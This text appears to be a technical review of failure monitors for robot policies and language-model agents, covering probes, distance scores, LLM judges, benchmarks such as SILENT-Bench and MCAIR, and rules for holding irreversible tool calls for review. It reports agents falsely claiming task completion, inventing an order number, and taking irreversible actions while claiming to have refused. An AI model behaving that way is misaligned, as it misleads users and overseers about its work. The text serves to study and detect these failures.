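When Mahato and Ren applied the probe to camera jitter without retraining it, its AUROC fell to 0.689, still above the 0.5 expected by chance. This is evidence that the probe did not recognise only the black rectangle, though it might still respond to poor image quality or task progress. The jitter episodes also shared tasks, starting positions and seed with the training episodes. The probe could not be tested on colour shift because none of the 100 colour-shift episodes failed. This is strange because the policy failed 43 times on unaltered images from the same starting positions,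 and it may indicate an error in the run or its log.

### Learning from successful runs alone

Collecting failures on a real robot is slow and can damage equipment, and no collection covers every way to fail. Xu and colleagues therefore designed FAIL-Detect to learn only from successful runs. Its most consistent score, logpZO, reads the robot's state and the image features that the policy receives. A network learns to turn these observations into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. If O is the observation and f(O) is the change that the network makes, then

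Z = O + f(O)

score = ‖Z‖²

Familiar observations land where the noise usually lies, while unfamiliar ones can land farther out and get a higher score. FAIL-Detect compares this score with a conformal threshold that varies over the run and is set to target false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

The researchers tested several scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a camera that moved up 10 centimetres during the run. They also tested them on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good runs without an alarm. Chance is 50%. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the results of the best-performing score in each test, and a user would not know in advance which score that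 was.

The alarms generally came before a successful run would have ended, while STAC's often came much later. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC took an average of 352 steps to detect a failure. Replacing its fixed threshold with one that varied over the run cut that average to 119 steps, which means that much of the delay came from the threshold rather than the sampled actions.

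False alarms were a serious problem on the real robot when conditions changed. The researchers crumpled the towel and placed a spatula beside it, or used a green towel after training the policy with white and grey ones. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most scores did worse, and in some tests they flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that these runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have indicated poor performance.

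Recalibrating the thresholds on successful runs in the new conditions reduced the problem, but someone has to collect those runs first. The calibration sets on the robot were also small. In one test, only 12 runs determined the width of the threshold band, but a conformal guarantee of 5% requires at least 19 runs.

### Detecting failures on new tasks

Users can give a VLA an instruction that was not in its training data. A novelty detector may flag the new task even if the robot does it well. Gu and colleagues instead trained SAFE on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tested it on others. One version computes

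sₜ = Σ σ(g(eᵢ)), summed over steps i = 1 to t

where eᵢ is the policy's final-layer feature vector at step i, g is a small network, and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. Training requires only a label for each whole run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

Across four combinations of policy and simulated tasks, this version averaged an AUROC of 0.780 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.739 for the best nearest-neighbour score and 0.675 for Mahalanobis distance. Both distance scores also used examples of failure, since each was an input's distance to features from successful runs minus its distance to features from failed runs. The difference between methods was largest for a π0 policy in the simulator SimplerEnv. There, moving from seen to unseen tasks lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.884 to 0.528, but SAFE's fell only from 0.895 to 0.848.

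SAFE's sum can only increase, which may be a weakness. If successful runs end early and failed ones continue to the time limit, the failed runs have more steps to accumulate a high score. The AUROC is based on the highest score in each run, so it could partly reflect run length. Comparing scores at the same time step would remove this effect.

Gu and colleagues also tested SAFE on a real Franka robot arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each and holding out three tasks at a time. The summing version again had the highest AUROC. In the two failed runs that the paper illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, but in simulation SAFE sometimes raised the alarm before the point where a person judged that the run had failed.

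SAFE's conformal threshold limits false alarms only if new successful runs resemble the calibration runs, which came from seen tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) examines this problem with a probe called VLA-TuG. On unseen tasks, its limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. Training on the part of each run just before the failure raised VLA-TuG's early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative at the same false-alarm rate. The 86% and 30% figures are best cases, so typical gains may be smaller.

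Like FAIL-Detect, other successors avoid using failure data. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance of final-layer features with a check that successive action chunks agree where they overlap. This check uses chunks the policy has already generated, so it needs no extra samples. *Progress Probes $P^2$* estimates task progress and looks for runs that depart from the expected progress. This could detect a robot that has stalled in a familiar-looking position, which a distance score might miss.

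### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that scores the current scene with a predictor that scores the likely result of the next actions. The detector passes camera images through a frozen DINOv2 network, compresses the result to a vector z, and converts z to a risk between 0 and 1. It is trained to output 0 throughout a successful run and a risk that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a failed run.

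The predictor takes the current images' features and the next H actions that the policy proposes, and estimates how they will change the vector:

ẑ = z + Δ(scene, a₁, …, a_H)

predicted risk = r(ẑ)

The function r is the one the detector uses for the current scene. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its own threshold. ReAP doesn't read the policy's internal features, so a collapse inside the policy does not directly affect it.

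Liu and colleagues tested ReAP with OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO-10, and with π0.5 and another policy, Fast-WAM, on simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They compared it with three OOD scores: logpZO, RND and FIPER. RND trains a network on familiar data to imitate a fixed random network, then uses its imitation error as the score. FIPER combines the novelty of the scene with uncertainty about the action. In three of the four settings, the best OOD score had higher balanced accuracy than ReAP. With OpenVLA, for example, the best OOD score reached 0.808 and ReAP 0.770. ReAP's advantage was mainly in timing, since it did best in all four settings on a measure that gives more credit for earlier detection.

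To estimate lead times, the researchers used a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find when each failure on LIBERO-10 began. The table gives averages over five threshold settings, with nominal false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%. The table's false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and number of failures caught. The timings assume 535 steps per failed run, the length given in the paper.

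| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures caught | OpenVLA: good runs flagged | OpenVLA: alarm timing | π0: failures caught | π0: good runs flagged | π0: alarm timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | 43 steps before | 78% | 5% | 24 steps before |
| SAFE, summing version | 49% | 12% | 27 steps after | 84% | 11% | 10 steps after |
| logpZO | 30% | 24% | 40 steps after | 84% | 12% | 52 steps after |
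| RND | 67% | 24% | 74 steps after | 84% | 9% | 24 steps after |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | 261 steps after | 85% | 12% | 95 steps after |
| STAC | – | – | – | 94% | 78% | 41 steps before |

The timings cover only the failures each monitor caught. STAC raised early alarms on π0 but also flagged 78% of good runs. ReAP did much better on π0, with a lead of 24 steps and false alarms in only 5% of good runs. On OpenVLA, its longer lead came with false alarms in more than a quarter of good runs. The lead times are also uncertain because a model estimated when each failure began. If its estimates were consistently 24 steps too late, ReAP's lead on π0 would disappear.

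How SAFE compares with ReAP depends on how SAFE was trained. Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with the same gradually rising labels as ReAP, which made its alarms earlier but less accurate. When every step of a failed run had the same label instead, SAFE's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA was 0.797, higher than ReAP's, but it detected failures 93% of the way through a run on average, counting missed failures as 100%.

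Much of ReAP's lead time probably comes from training on failed runs, which can teach both its predictor and its detector to recognise scenes that often precede a failure. Predicting consequences does not seem to explain most of the lead. OpenVLA proposes one action at a time, so the predictor looked only one step ahead, yet the average lead was 43 steps. On π0, looking 10 steps ahead was barely better than looking one step ahead, and 30 steps was slightly worse. The predictor did use the proposed actions, since its results worsened when the researchers substituted actions from another run of the same task. Still, the detector alone did nearly as well as the predictor alone.

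New tasks are difficult for ReAP too. When Liu and colleagues trained it on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other three, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.677, compared with 0.661 for RND and 0.653 for SAFE. The differences are smaller than ReAP's standard deviation of 0.070 across three repetitions. The thresholds also came from runs of the new tasks, which a robot facing a task for the first time would not have.

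RoboMeter, an external vision-language model that estimates task progress from video, did about as well as ReAP's detector on OpenVLA but was slower. After fine-tuning, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.739, compared with 0.744 for the detector, and took 109 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 10. RoboMeter also gave some failed runs high progress scores, perhaps because it missed small visual differences between success and failure.

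On a real two-armed robot controlled by π0.5, ReAP had higher balanced accuracy than SAFE on all three tasks: 0.713 versus 0.688 for folding cloth, 0.900 versus 0.892 for stacking plates, and 0.800 versus 0.681 for picking up cubes. Each task had only 40 test runs, and the policy stacked the plates successfully in 75% of them, so that test had about 10 failures. Catching one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points, while the two monitors differed by only 0.8 points on that task. The robot ignored every alarm so that the researchers could compare all the monitors on the same runs, so the results do not show how many failures the robot could have avoided by stopping.

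## Monitors that read language-model agents

A software agent can fail without the visible signs that a failed robot run usually leaves, such as a broken plate or a gripper that has stopped moving. In a silent failure, a tool-using agent misses its goal, but nothing crashes, no error appears in the logs, and the agent's last message to the user is fluent and polite.

Agents themselves often overlook faults that come without an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and introduced faults into their tools. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, they did so in only 58.8%. Even that figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no added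 fault. Adding a prompt instruction to check every result made no difference.

An agent that accepts a wrong value is unlikely to flag it as wrong, so a monitor that reads only the transcript may find nothing unusual. The agent's activations might still differ from those in successful runs.

### Stopping short and putting the goal out of reach

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) divides silent failures into omissions, where the agent stops too early but the goal is still reachable, and harmful actions, where some step makes the goal unreachable. The database agent from the earlier example commits an omission if it gives up without touching a table, and a harmful action if it deletes the protected rows.

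The SILENT-Bench benchmark uses tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer by looking up and changing records. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one that a set of reference actions produces, regardless of what the agent told the customer. To find where a failed run went wrong, a program replays it and checks after each step whether the reference actions can still produce the right database. The decisive step is the first one after which they no longer can.

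In the main set of 660 runs, the agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which succeeded in only 64. Replay could verify a decisive step in 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%): 56 of 154 in the airline tasks and 10 of 442 in the retail tasks. The other 530 failures were omissions, and many ended with the agent transferring the customer to a person. In a typical omission, from a run with a larger version of the model, the agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer without changing the reservation.

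SILENT-Bench therefore mostly tests whether a monitor can detect an agent that gives up, and provides much less evidence about harmful writes, which matter more when actions are irreversible. The mix of failures differs for other agents and tasks. In the newer τ²-bench, replay found a decisive step in 63.3% of failures by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on retail tasks and 87.4% on telecom tasks. Naagarajan and Streif could not test their monitor there because they had too few successful runs, and those were unrepresentative. Even a verified decisive step may be reversible, since a person might repair the database with actions outside the reference set.

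### Distance from successful runs

The monitor reads the agent's final-layer vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the agent writes its next message or tool call. For each of the vector's d coordinates, it stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the steps of successful runs. The score of step t is

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where hₜ is the vector at that step and the division by σ is separate for each coordinate. This is Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between coordinates, rescaled so that an ordinary step scores about 1.

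If a vector has four coordinates, three of them one standard deviation from their means and the fourth five, the score is √(28/4), or about 2.6. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, one coordinate at five standard deviations and the rest at one would raise the score only from 1 to about 1.003. As with Mahalanobis distance on image features, ordinary variation in the other coordinates can hide the loss of a fact that only a few coordinates encode.

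A run's score is the highest score of any of its steps. The threshold is set so that about 10% of successful runs trigger an alarm. Naagarajan and Streif call the method label-free because neither the reference nor the threshold uses failed runs, but someone still has to confirm which runs succeeded. In the main tests, they left each successful run out of the reference before scoring it, because including its steps would make the run look more normal.

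### Activations against transcripts and judges

The table gives the AUROC of each monitor on the 660 runs. The text monitor uses a small language model to turn the agent's messages into a vector, then measures its distance from the average vector for successful runs. The judge, another open model called Mistral-Small-24B, reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the run failed.

| Monitor | All runs | Airline | Retail |
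|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Transcript text | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations did best, but step count came fairly close, trailing by only 0.014 on the airline tasks. The main statistical tests compared activations with transcript length and transcript text, not with step count, and the 95% intervals for activations (0.708 to 0.857) and step count (0.652 to 0.777) overlap. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC of activations fell to 0.679. Part of this dependence on length may come from scoring each run by its highest value, which tends to be higher in longer runs. The retail tasks give the best evidence that activations add information beyond run length, which was a poor predictor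 there, but only 18 retail runs succeeded.

The figure of 0.551 understates how well the transcript-text monitor did within each domain. Its results also depended on which model played the customer. In a smaller set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, its AUROC was 0.805, close to the activation monitor's 0.781. With an open model as the customer, the text monitor's AUROC fell to 0.547 and the activation monitor's rose to 0.810. An operator who tests a text monitor on simulated customers may therefore get quite different results with real ones.

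The judge classified 99% of runs as failures, and 90% had actually failed, but its probabilities did not rank failures above successes. Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to the tasks, because success depends on the database, some tasks require no change to it, and a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as an omission. They tested one judge with one prompt, so a judge that could read the task specification and inspect the database might do much better. They also cite Advani (2026), in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-bench.

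Many of these failures involved a tool error, which a simple program could find in the log. In distinguishing 73 failures without a tool error from 62 successes, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.624, with an interval of 0.523 to 0.720. The text monitor had an AUROC of 0.582, with an interval that included chance. The 0.624 figure is the most relevant to silent failures, and it is too low to justify stopping runs based on the activation monitor alone. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using that monitor to rank runs for human review, partly because most alarms are false when failures are rare.

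The one result on wrong writes comes from 165 runs, 144 of which failed. In 82 of the failures, the agent made a wrong call to a tool that changes the database, and in the other 62 it gave up. Activations separated the wrong calls from successes with an AUROC of 0.902, and the cases where it gave up with 0.763. Text did about equally well, with 0.938 and 0.750. All four numbers are probably too high, because this analysis did not leave successful runs out of the reference. The replay results imply that only about 13 of the 144 failures made the goal unreachable, so most of the wrong calls did no lasting damage. In one of them, the agent tried to exchange items from an order number it had made up, and the database rejected the call.

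### Naming the step that went wrong

Some monitors also try to identify the step at which a run failed. In three sets of SILENT-Bench runs, a baseline that always selects the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

The rule works because omissions have no decisive step, and the benchmark by convention labels them at the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. In 14 of the 34 failed airline runs by the 8-billion-parameter model, the agent also took only one step, so there was no other step to choose. On the 38 failures where replay had verified a decisive step and the test could be run, the best fixed-position rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

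Choosing the step with the most unusual activations was correct in 31%, 53% and 12% of cases in the same three sets, far less often than the last-step rule. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also did worse than the rule, often because it named an early cause instead of the step where the agent gave up. Explaining the labelling convention to Mistral-Small-24B raised its accuracy on one set from 41% to 85%, so much of that judge's apparent error came from using a different definition of the label.

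A published accuracy for this task therefore means little without the accuracy of a fixed-position rule on the same runs. Some methods do beat such a rule. On part of another benchmark, Who&When, the RAFFLES method named the right step in 51.6% of runs, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step.

### Unsupported claims of completion

Users often read only an agent's final report, so a false claim of success can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, built a monitor for reports that claim or imply a task is complete when the run does not support this. They do not treat this mismatch as evidence that the agent meant to deceive. An agent that fails a task but admits it could not open a file has reported faithfully.

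They collected 3,210 runs from three open models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B). Some tasks were impossible because the file reader was broken, the file was irrelevant or the document to download did not exist. Others were similar, but the agent could complete them. The impossible tasks produced 940 false claims of completion and 839 honest reports of failure. People read the final reports to tell the two apart. The other 1,431 runs were successes.

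The monitor is a linear probe trained on these labels. Its input joins three vectors from one layer: the first step's vector, a weighted average for the two or three steps before the current one, and the current step's vector. On held-out tasks, its AUROC was 0.923, 0.909 and 0.934 for the three models. The best language-model judges, which read the instruction, the files and some or all of the transcript, reached 0.844, 0.825 and 0.838. Judges were much more useful here than in SILENT-Bench, probably because these transcripts often show that a file never opened or a download failed.

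All the false claims came from impossible tasks, so a probe could score well just by recognising that a task was impossible. Successes make up 63% of the faithful runs. A probe that separated them perfectly from false claims, but could not tell a false claim from an honest admission, would have an AUROC of

0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 0.815

The actual probes did better than this. If the test runs had the same mix as the whole collection, the probes must have separated false claims from honest admissions with an AUROC of at least about 0.75 for every model. That is good evidence of a real signal, though the signal is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

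The probe can also run at each step, using only the steps so far. In runs that ended in a false claim, the average risk score was already higher before the final report. It rose gradually in Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B and was high from early on in Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues report averages across runs, which do not show how early an alarm would come in a single run or how many good runs would trigger one. An early difference may also mean that the probe recognised the kind of task from the instruction.

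The probe can fail entirely on new kinds of task. When it was trained without any web-search tasks, its AUROC on them for Qwen3-8B was 0.498, which is about chance. Adding four labelled examples of each outcome under each type of prompt raised the AUROC to 0.842.

### Asking the agent to check its own work

MCAIR also intervenes when the risk score exceeds 0.5 during a run, telling the agent to stop working on the task and check whether it obtained the evidence it needs. A second check can revise the final report. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a false claim, with and without these corrections. The runs used three kinds of prompt: one telling the agent not to give up, one with no such instruction, and one telling it to report its limitations.

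| Prompt | Gemma3-12B, without | Gemma3-12B, with | Qwen3-8B, without | Qwen3-8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| No instruction | 57.9% | 19.3% | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average reduction was 40.6 percentage points. Instructing the model to report limitations achieved much of this reduction for Qwen3-8B with almost no downside, and combining the instruction with the corrections worked best for both models.

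This experiment used only impossible tasks, so it did not measure how often the corrections would interrupt a run that was going well. They would probably interrupt some, because 22% to 27% of the probe's alarms in the detection tests were false. Xu and colleagues also did not compare their system with one that gives every run the same self-check, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the probe rather than the wording of the check.

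One agent was asked to download a particular document about the Human Genome Project, but it used a different one with a similar title and reported success. It repeatedly failed to correct the mistake. The risk score was still 0.89 after the last permitted correction attempt, but the system returned the agent's report anyway. In another case, an agent named the "final ingredient" of a puzzle from a presentation that contained only filler text, and the probe's score was 0.0004, too low to raise an alarm.

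A corrected report also does not undo what the agent has done. If the database agent has already deleted the protected rows, an honest report only helps someone discover the loss sooner.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

A model writes a tool call as text before any software executes it, so a monitor can check the call before it can do harm. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, using 18 open models and 750 short tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. For each model, they trained linear probes on the activations at a call's last token to predict whether the call was wrong. The errors included plausible but incorrect values in the right format, which a syntax check cannot catch.

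Among models that wrote at least 80% of their tool calls correctly, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion. To catch 90% of the errors, a probe on a larger model had to flag about 34% of correct calls on average, while one on a smaller model had to flag 50% to 60%. If a larger model made 100 errors in 1,000 calls, its probe would stop 90 of the errors along with about 306 correct calls. Stopping that many correct calls might be acceptable for a few dangerous tools, but not for every call.

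The probes may also rely partly on the programming language as a shortcut. The tasks covered functions in Python, Java and JavaScript, and the models made far more errors in the last two. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 54 of its 79 errors but only 96 of its 671 correct calls on Java and JavaScript tasks. A probe that detected only whether the function was in Python would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.77. Yeats and colleagues trained each probe on all the languages together, so their results do not show how well it finds errors within one language. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) cites recent warnings that probes can pick up such incidental cues unless tests control for them.

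Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some types of error and tested them on others. The AUROC was above 0.75 for many models. They take this as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness in general, but the programming language could explain some of the transfer too.

Other studies look even earlier. According to *Structured but Silent* (2026), Healy and colleagues (2026) found that activations indicate the risk of a hallucinated tool choice, and Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe can tell, before the model writes anything, whether a request needs a tool. But detecting that a request needs a tool does not show whether a particular call is wrong. The database agent's delete command, for example, would use the right tool with valid arguments and be wrong only because of a comment the agent had read many steps earlier. The leaderboard tasks are short and clearly specified,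 so they do not test for such errors.

### Learning from failures or from successes alone

A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which differences in the activations go with failure, while a distance score counts every difference from past successes as a sign of possible failure. With enough relevant examples, the probe should therefore do better. Comparing the AUROCs from MCAIR and SILENT-Bench would not test this, because the two studies used different tasks, agents and definitions of failure.

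Naagarajan and Streif compared a distance score with a labelled probe on the same 165 runs. They report AUROCs of 0.842 for the distance score and 0.793 for the probe, and conclude that the lack of failure labels did not hurt performance. But the distance score had an advantage, because each successful run was part of the reference it was measured against, while the probe was tested only on runs it had not been trained on. With successful runs left out of the reference, the distance score's AUROC on the same data was 0.781, slightly below the probe's. A fair reading is that the two methods performed about equally, on a set with only 21 successful runs.

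The distance score is easier to set up when failures are rare or varied. In SILENT-Bench, its AUROC changed little when the reference set shrank from 21 successful runs to 5. The same was true when about 30% of the reference runs were failures, probably because most steps before an agent gives up are normal. A labelled probe, by contrast, may miss failures unlike those in its training data, as the web-search result suggests.

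### What each monitor needs to read

Many companies use closed models through an API that returns text but not activations. These companies cannot use the distance score or either kind of probe unless the model's provider supplies the activations or runs the monitor for them. The table lists what each approach requires.

| Monitor | Reads during the run | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score | Activations | Confirmed successes |
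| Labelled probe | Activations | Labelled successes and failures |
| Transcript text | The agent's messages | Confirmed successes |
| Language-model judge | Messages, and ideally files and tool results | A prompt, and a further model call for each check |
| Step count | The log | Some normal runs |
| Rules about tool use | The log | A list of the tools each task requires |

For closed models, SILENT-Bench's procedure omits activations and uses tool errors and transcript text. Tool errors alone had an AUROC of 0.684 on the smaller set of runs. On the main set, the step count outperformed both the text monitor and the judge, so it is worth trying first. A judge is a better choice when the transcript contains the evidence, as it often did in the MCAIR tests. In those tests, a judge took about 1 to 3 seconds per run, while the probe took less than 0.2 milliseconds per step once it had the activations.

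Rules about tool use can catch specific omissions without reading a model's activations. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested such rules on agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The researchers withheld either the tools for navigating the document or those for cross-checking the value, but made sure the final value was correct, so checking only the answer would not reveal the omission. The rules flagged all 50 such runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none of 207 normal results from three models. They also caught every completed case with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B. The test design explains this success, because the missing tools were exactly the ones the rules looked for. The same rules would miss an agent that used every required tool on the wrong datasheet.

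Even with an open model, the software that runs it may not give access to every layer's activations. Yeats and colleagues generated their tool calls with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which at the time gave access only to the last layer's activations. The probes tended to work best on the middle layers, so the researchers had to pass each prompt and response through the model again in a second program. An operator who wanted to check calls before executing them would have to do this second pass for every call or modify the software.

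Access to activations must also continue after the monitor is built. MCAIR needs a separate probe for each model, and SILENT-Bench's reference does not transfer reliably to a different agent. If a provider offered only a finished risk score, its customers would still need to test that score on their own tasks and repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.

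## Choosing which actions to hold for review

An alarm is only evidence that a run may be failing, and when failures are rare, most alarms are false. Stopping at every alarm would interrupt a lot of good work, but ignoring doubtful alarms would sometimes let the system take a harmful, irreversible action. Triage weighs the effort and delay of checking an action against the harm that the check is likely to prevent.

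### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the chance that the agent is failing, L the loss if the action goes wrong, r the share of errors that a review catches, and c the cost of a review, including the delay. If the system acts at once, its expected loss is pL. If it waits for a review, it pays c, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p(1 − r)L on average. Waiting is cheaper when c + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

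p × r × L > c

This example uses the monitor whose alarms had a precision of 1.8%, and assumes that reviews cost $20 each and catch 80% of errors. After an alarm, the probability of failure, p, is 0.018. The monitor raised no alarm in 94,915 of 100,000 runs, and 10 of those 94,915 runs were failures, so p without an alarm is about 0.0001.

| Alarm | Possible loss | p × r × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
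| Yes | $50,000, permanent | $708 | Hold |
| Yes | $200, repairable | $3 | Proceed |
| No | $50,000, permanent | $4 | Proceed |
| No | $1 million, permanent | $84 | Hold |

Solving for L gives a break-even loss of about $1,400 after an alarm and $237,000 without one. The monitor therefore affects the decision only for actions with a potential loss between those amounts. Actions with a smaller potential loss proceed even after an alarm, and those with a larger one wait for review even if there is no alarm.

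If each loss is $50,000, reviewing all 5,085 alarms would cost about $102,000 and prevent 72 losses, worth $3.6 million, even though 98% of the alarms are false. Reviewing the other 94,915 runs as well would cost another $1.9 million and prevent only 8 more losses, worth $400,000.

The worst actions need a review rule that does not depend on the monitor. Few operators can estimate a probability of failure as small as 0.0001, and that figure is an average over all kinds of failure, including those the monitor detects well. Suppose the agent starts work on a new kind of database, where it fails in 5% of runs, and its representations collapse so thoroughly that the monitor flags failing runs no more often than successful ones. The probability of failure is then 5% with or without an alarm, and reviewing a $50,000 action saves $2,000 on average, not $4. A rule that always holds deletions from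 production databases would catch these actions even if the activations looked normal.

The gate also has to act before the tool call runs and should not rely on the agent to stop itself. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when they should not act, describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

### Abstaining classifiers

The triage rule extends one that researchers have long used for classifiers. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a recognition system that may reject an input instead of labelling it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a cost-based form, in which the classifier abstains when the expected cost of its answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. If a wrong label costs $100 and passing the input to a person costs $10, the classifier should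 abstain whenever the chance of error is above 10%. Chow's rule is the triage rule with r = 1, because his model treats a rejected input as an avoided error. The same comparison gave the 80% threshold for the networks that learned to abstain during training.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A model's own confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so it is safer to estimate p from how often past runs with similar monitor scores failed, separately for each kind of task where there is enough data.

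### The value of waiting to learn more

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that people can develop now or later but can never restore, and whose value if left wild is still uncertain. They showed that when people expect to learn more about that value, preserving the land for now is worth more than a calculation that ignores the learning would suggest. They called the difference quasi-option value, and it exists even if people are not averse to risk.

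Suppose an agent can save $30 in storage by deleting some old database rows today, or $25 by deleting them tomorrow. There is a 1% chance that somebody needs the rows, and deleting them would then lose $2,000, so the average loss is $20. Deleting the rows is therefore worth $10 today and $5 tomorrow. If nobody will learn more overnight about whether the rows are needed, the agent should delete them today.

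If the records office will confirm by tomorrow whether anyone needs the rows, the agent can wait and delete them only if nobody does. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × $25 = $24.75. The quasi-option value is the $19.75 that learning adds to the value of waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from the option value that Dixit and Pindyck later defined for investments, which is the net gain from waiting, here $24.75 − $10 = $14.75.

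According to the OECD, this value arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn. If an agent can easily undo an action, it can act now and correct any mistake later. If a review provides no new information, delay achieves nothing. For example, holding a delete command overnight and then running it without anyone reading it makes it no safer, and r is zero.

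Waiting can have irreversible effects too. A robot that pauses for approval while a glass slips from its gripper loses the chance to save the glass. The cost c has to include such losses, so in many physical systems a person can review only the plan or the task beforehand, not individual movements.

### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI recommends basing an agent's level of failure detection on the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. The organization's examples of high stakes include access to sensitive financial data and the power to alter critical code, while those of wide affordances include memory that persists between sessions and the freedom to choose and combine tools.

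These factors correspond roughly to the terms of the expected-loss rule. Stakes and reversibility determine L, because the loss from a reversible action is the resources needed to undo it plus any harm done in the meantime. Switching off a hospital's network for ten minutes is reversible, but it can do great harm in that time, and few people would want an agent to do it without asking. Affordances mainly affect p, since an agent that chains many tools has more opportunities for one error to lead to another.

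Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. It offers these as examples, and they are too coarse for a program that has to classify individual tool calls.

### Lists of tools

A finer classification comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who define five classes and suggest a policy for each.

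| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | No recovery is possible | Never act without authorisation |

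An action is R1 only if the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An audit log might meet the first condition without meeting the others. An email to a customer is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because deleting it does not make the customer forget the contents.

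Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP lets developers attach hints to their tools, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive. The researchers converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and the results differed from the registry for 118. For 20 of those, the hints would have let a call proceed where the registry required approval, and for 41 the reverse was true. The hints cannot express class R2, which includes orders that someone can cancel for a fee.

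These differences do not show which classification is right. The researchers drafted the registry with AI assistance. One of them reviewed 148 of its ratings, also with AI assistance, and agreed with only 75, choosing a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6. Much of the disagreement concerned assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change. A company that adopts someone else's list should therefore check at least the tools that can do the most damage. Waghmare and Sufi's program treats any tool it does not recognise as R4, which is a sensible default for the same reason.

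*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed class with a score from 0 to 1. Before an agent changes anything, the program uses hand-written relations between tools to look for a sequence of calls that would reverse the change. An exact inverse can score up to 1. A partial remedy, such as cancelling a booking for a fee, scores less, and a step that nobody can reverse scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If one step scores 0.95 and another 0.7, the sequence scores 0.7, and POLAR refuses the call because the threshold is 0.8.

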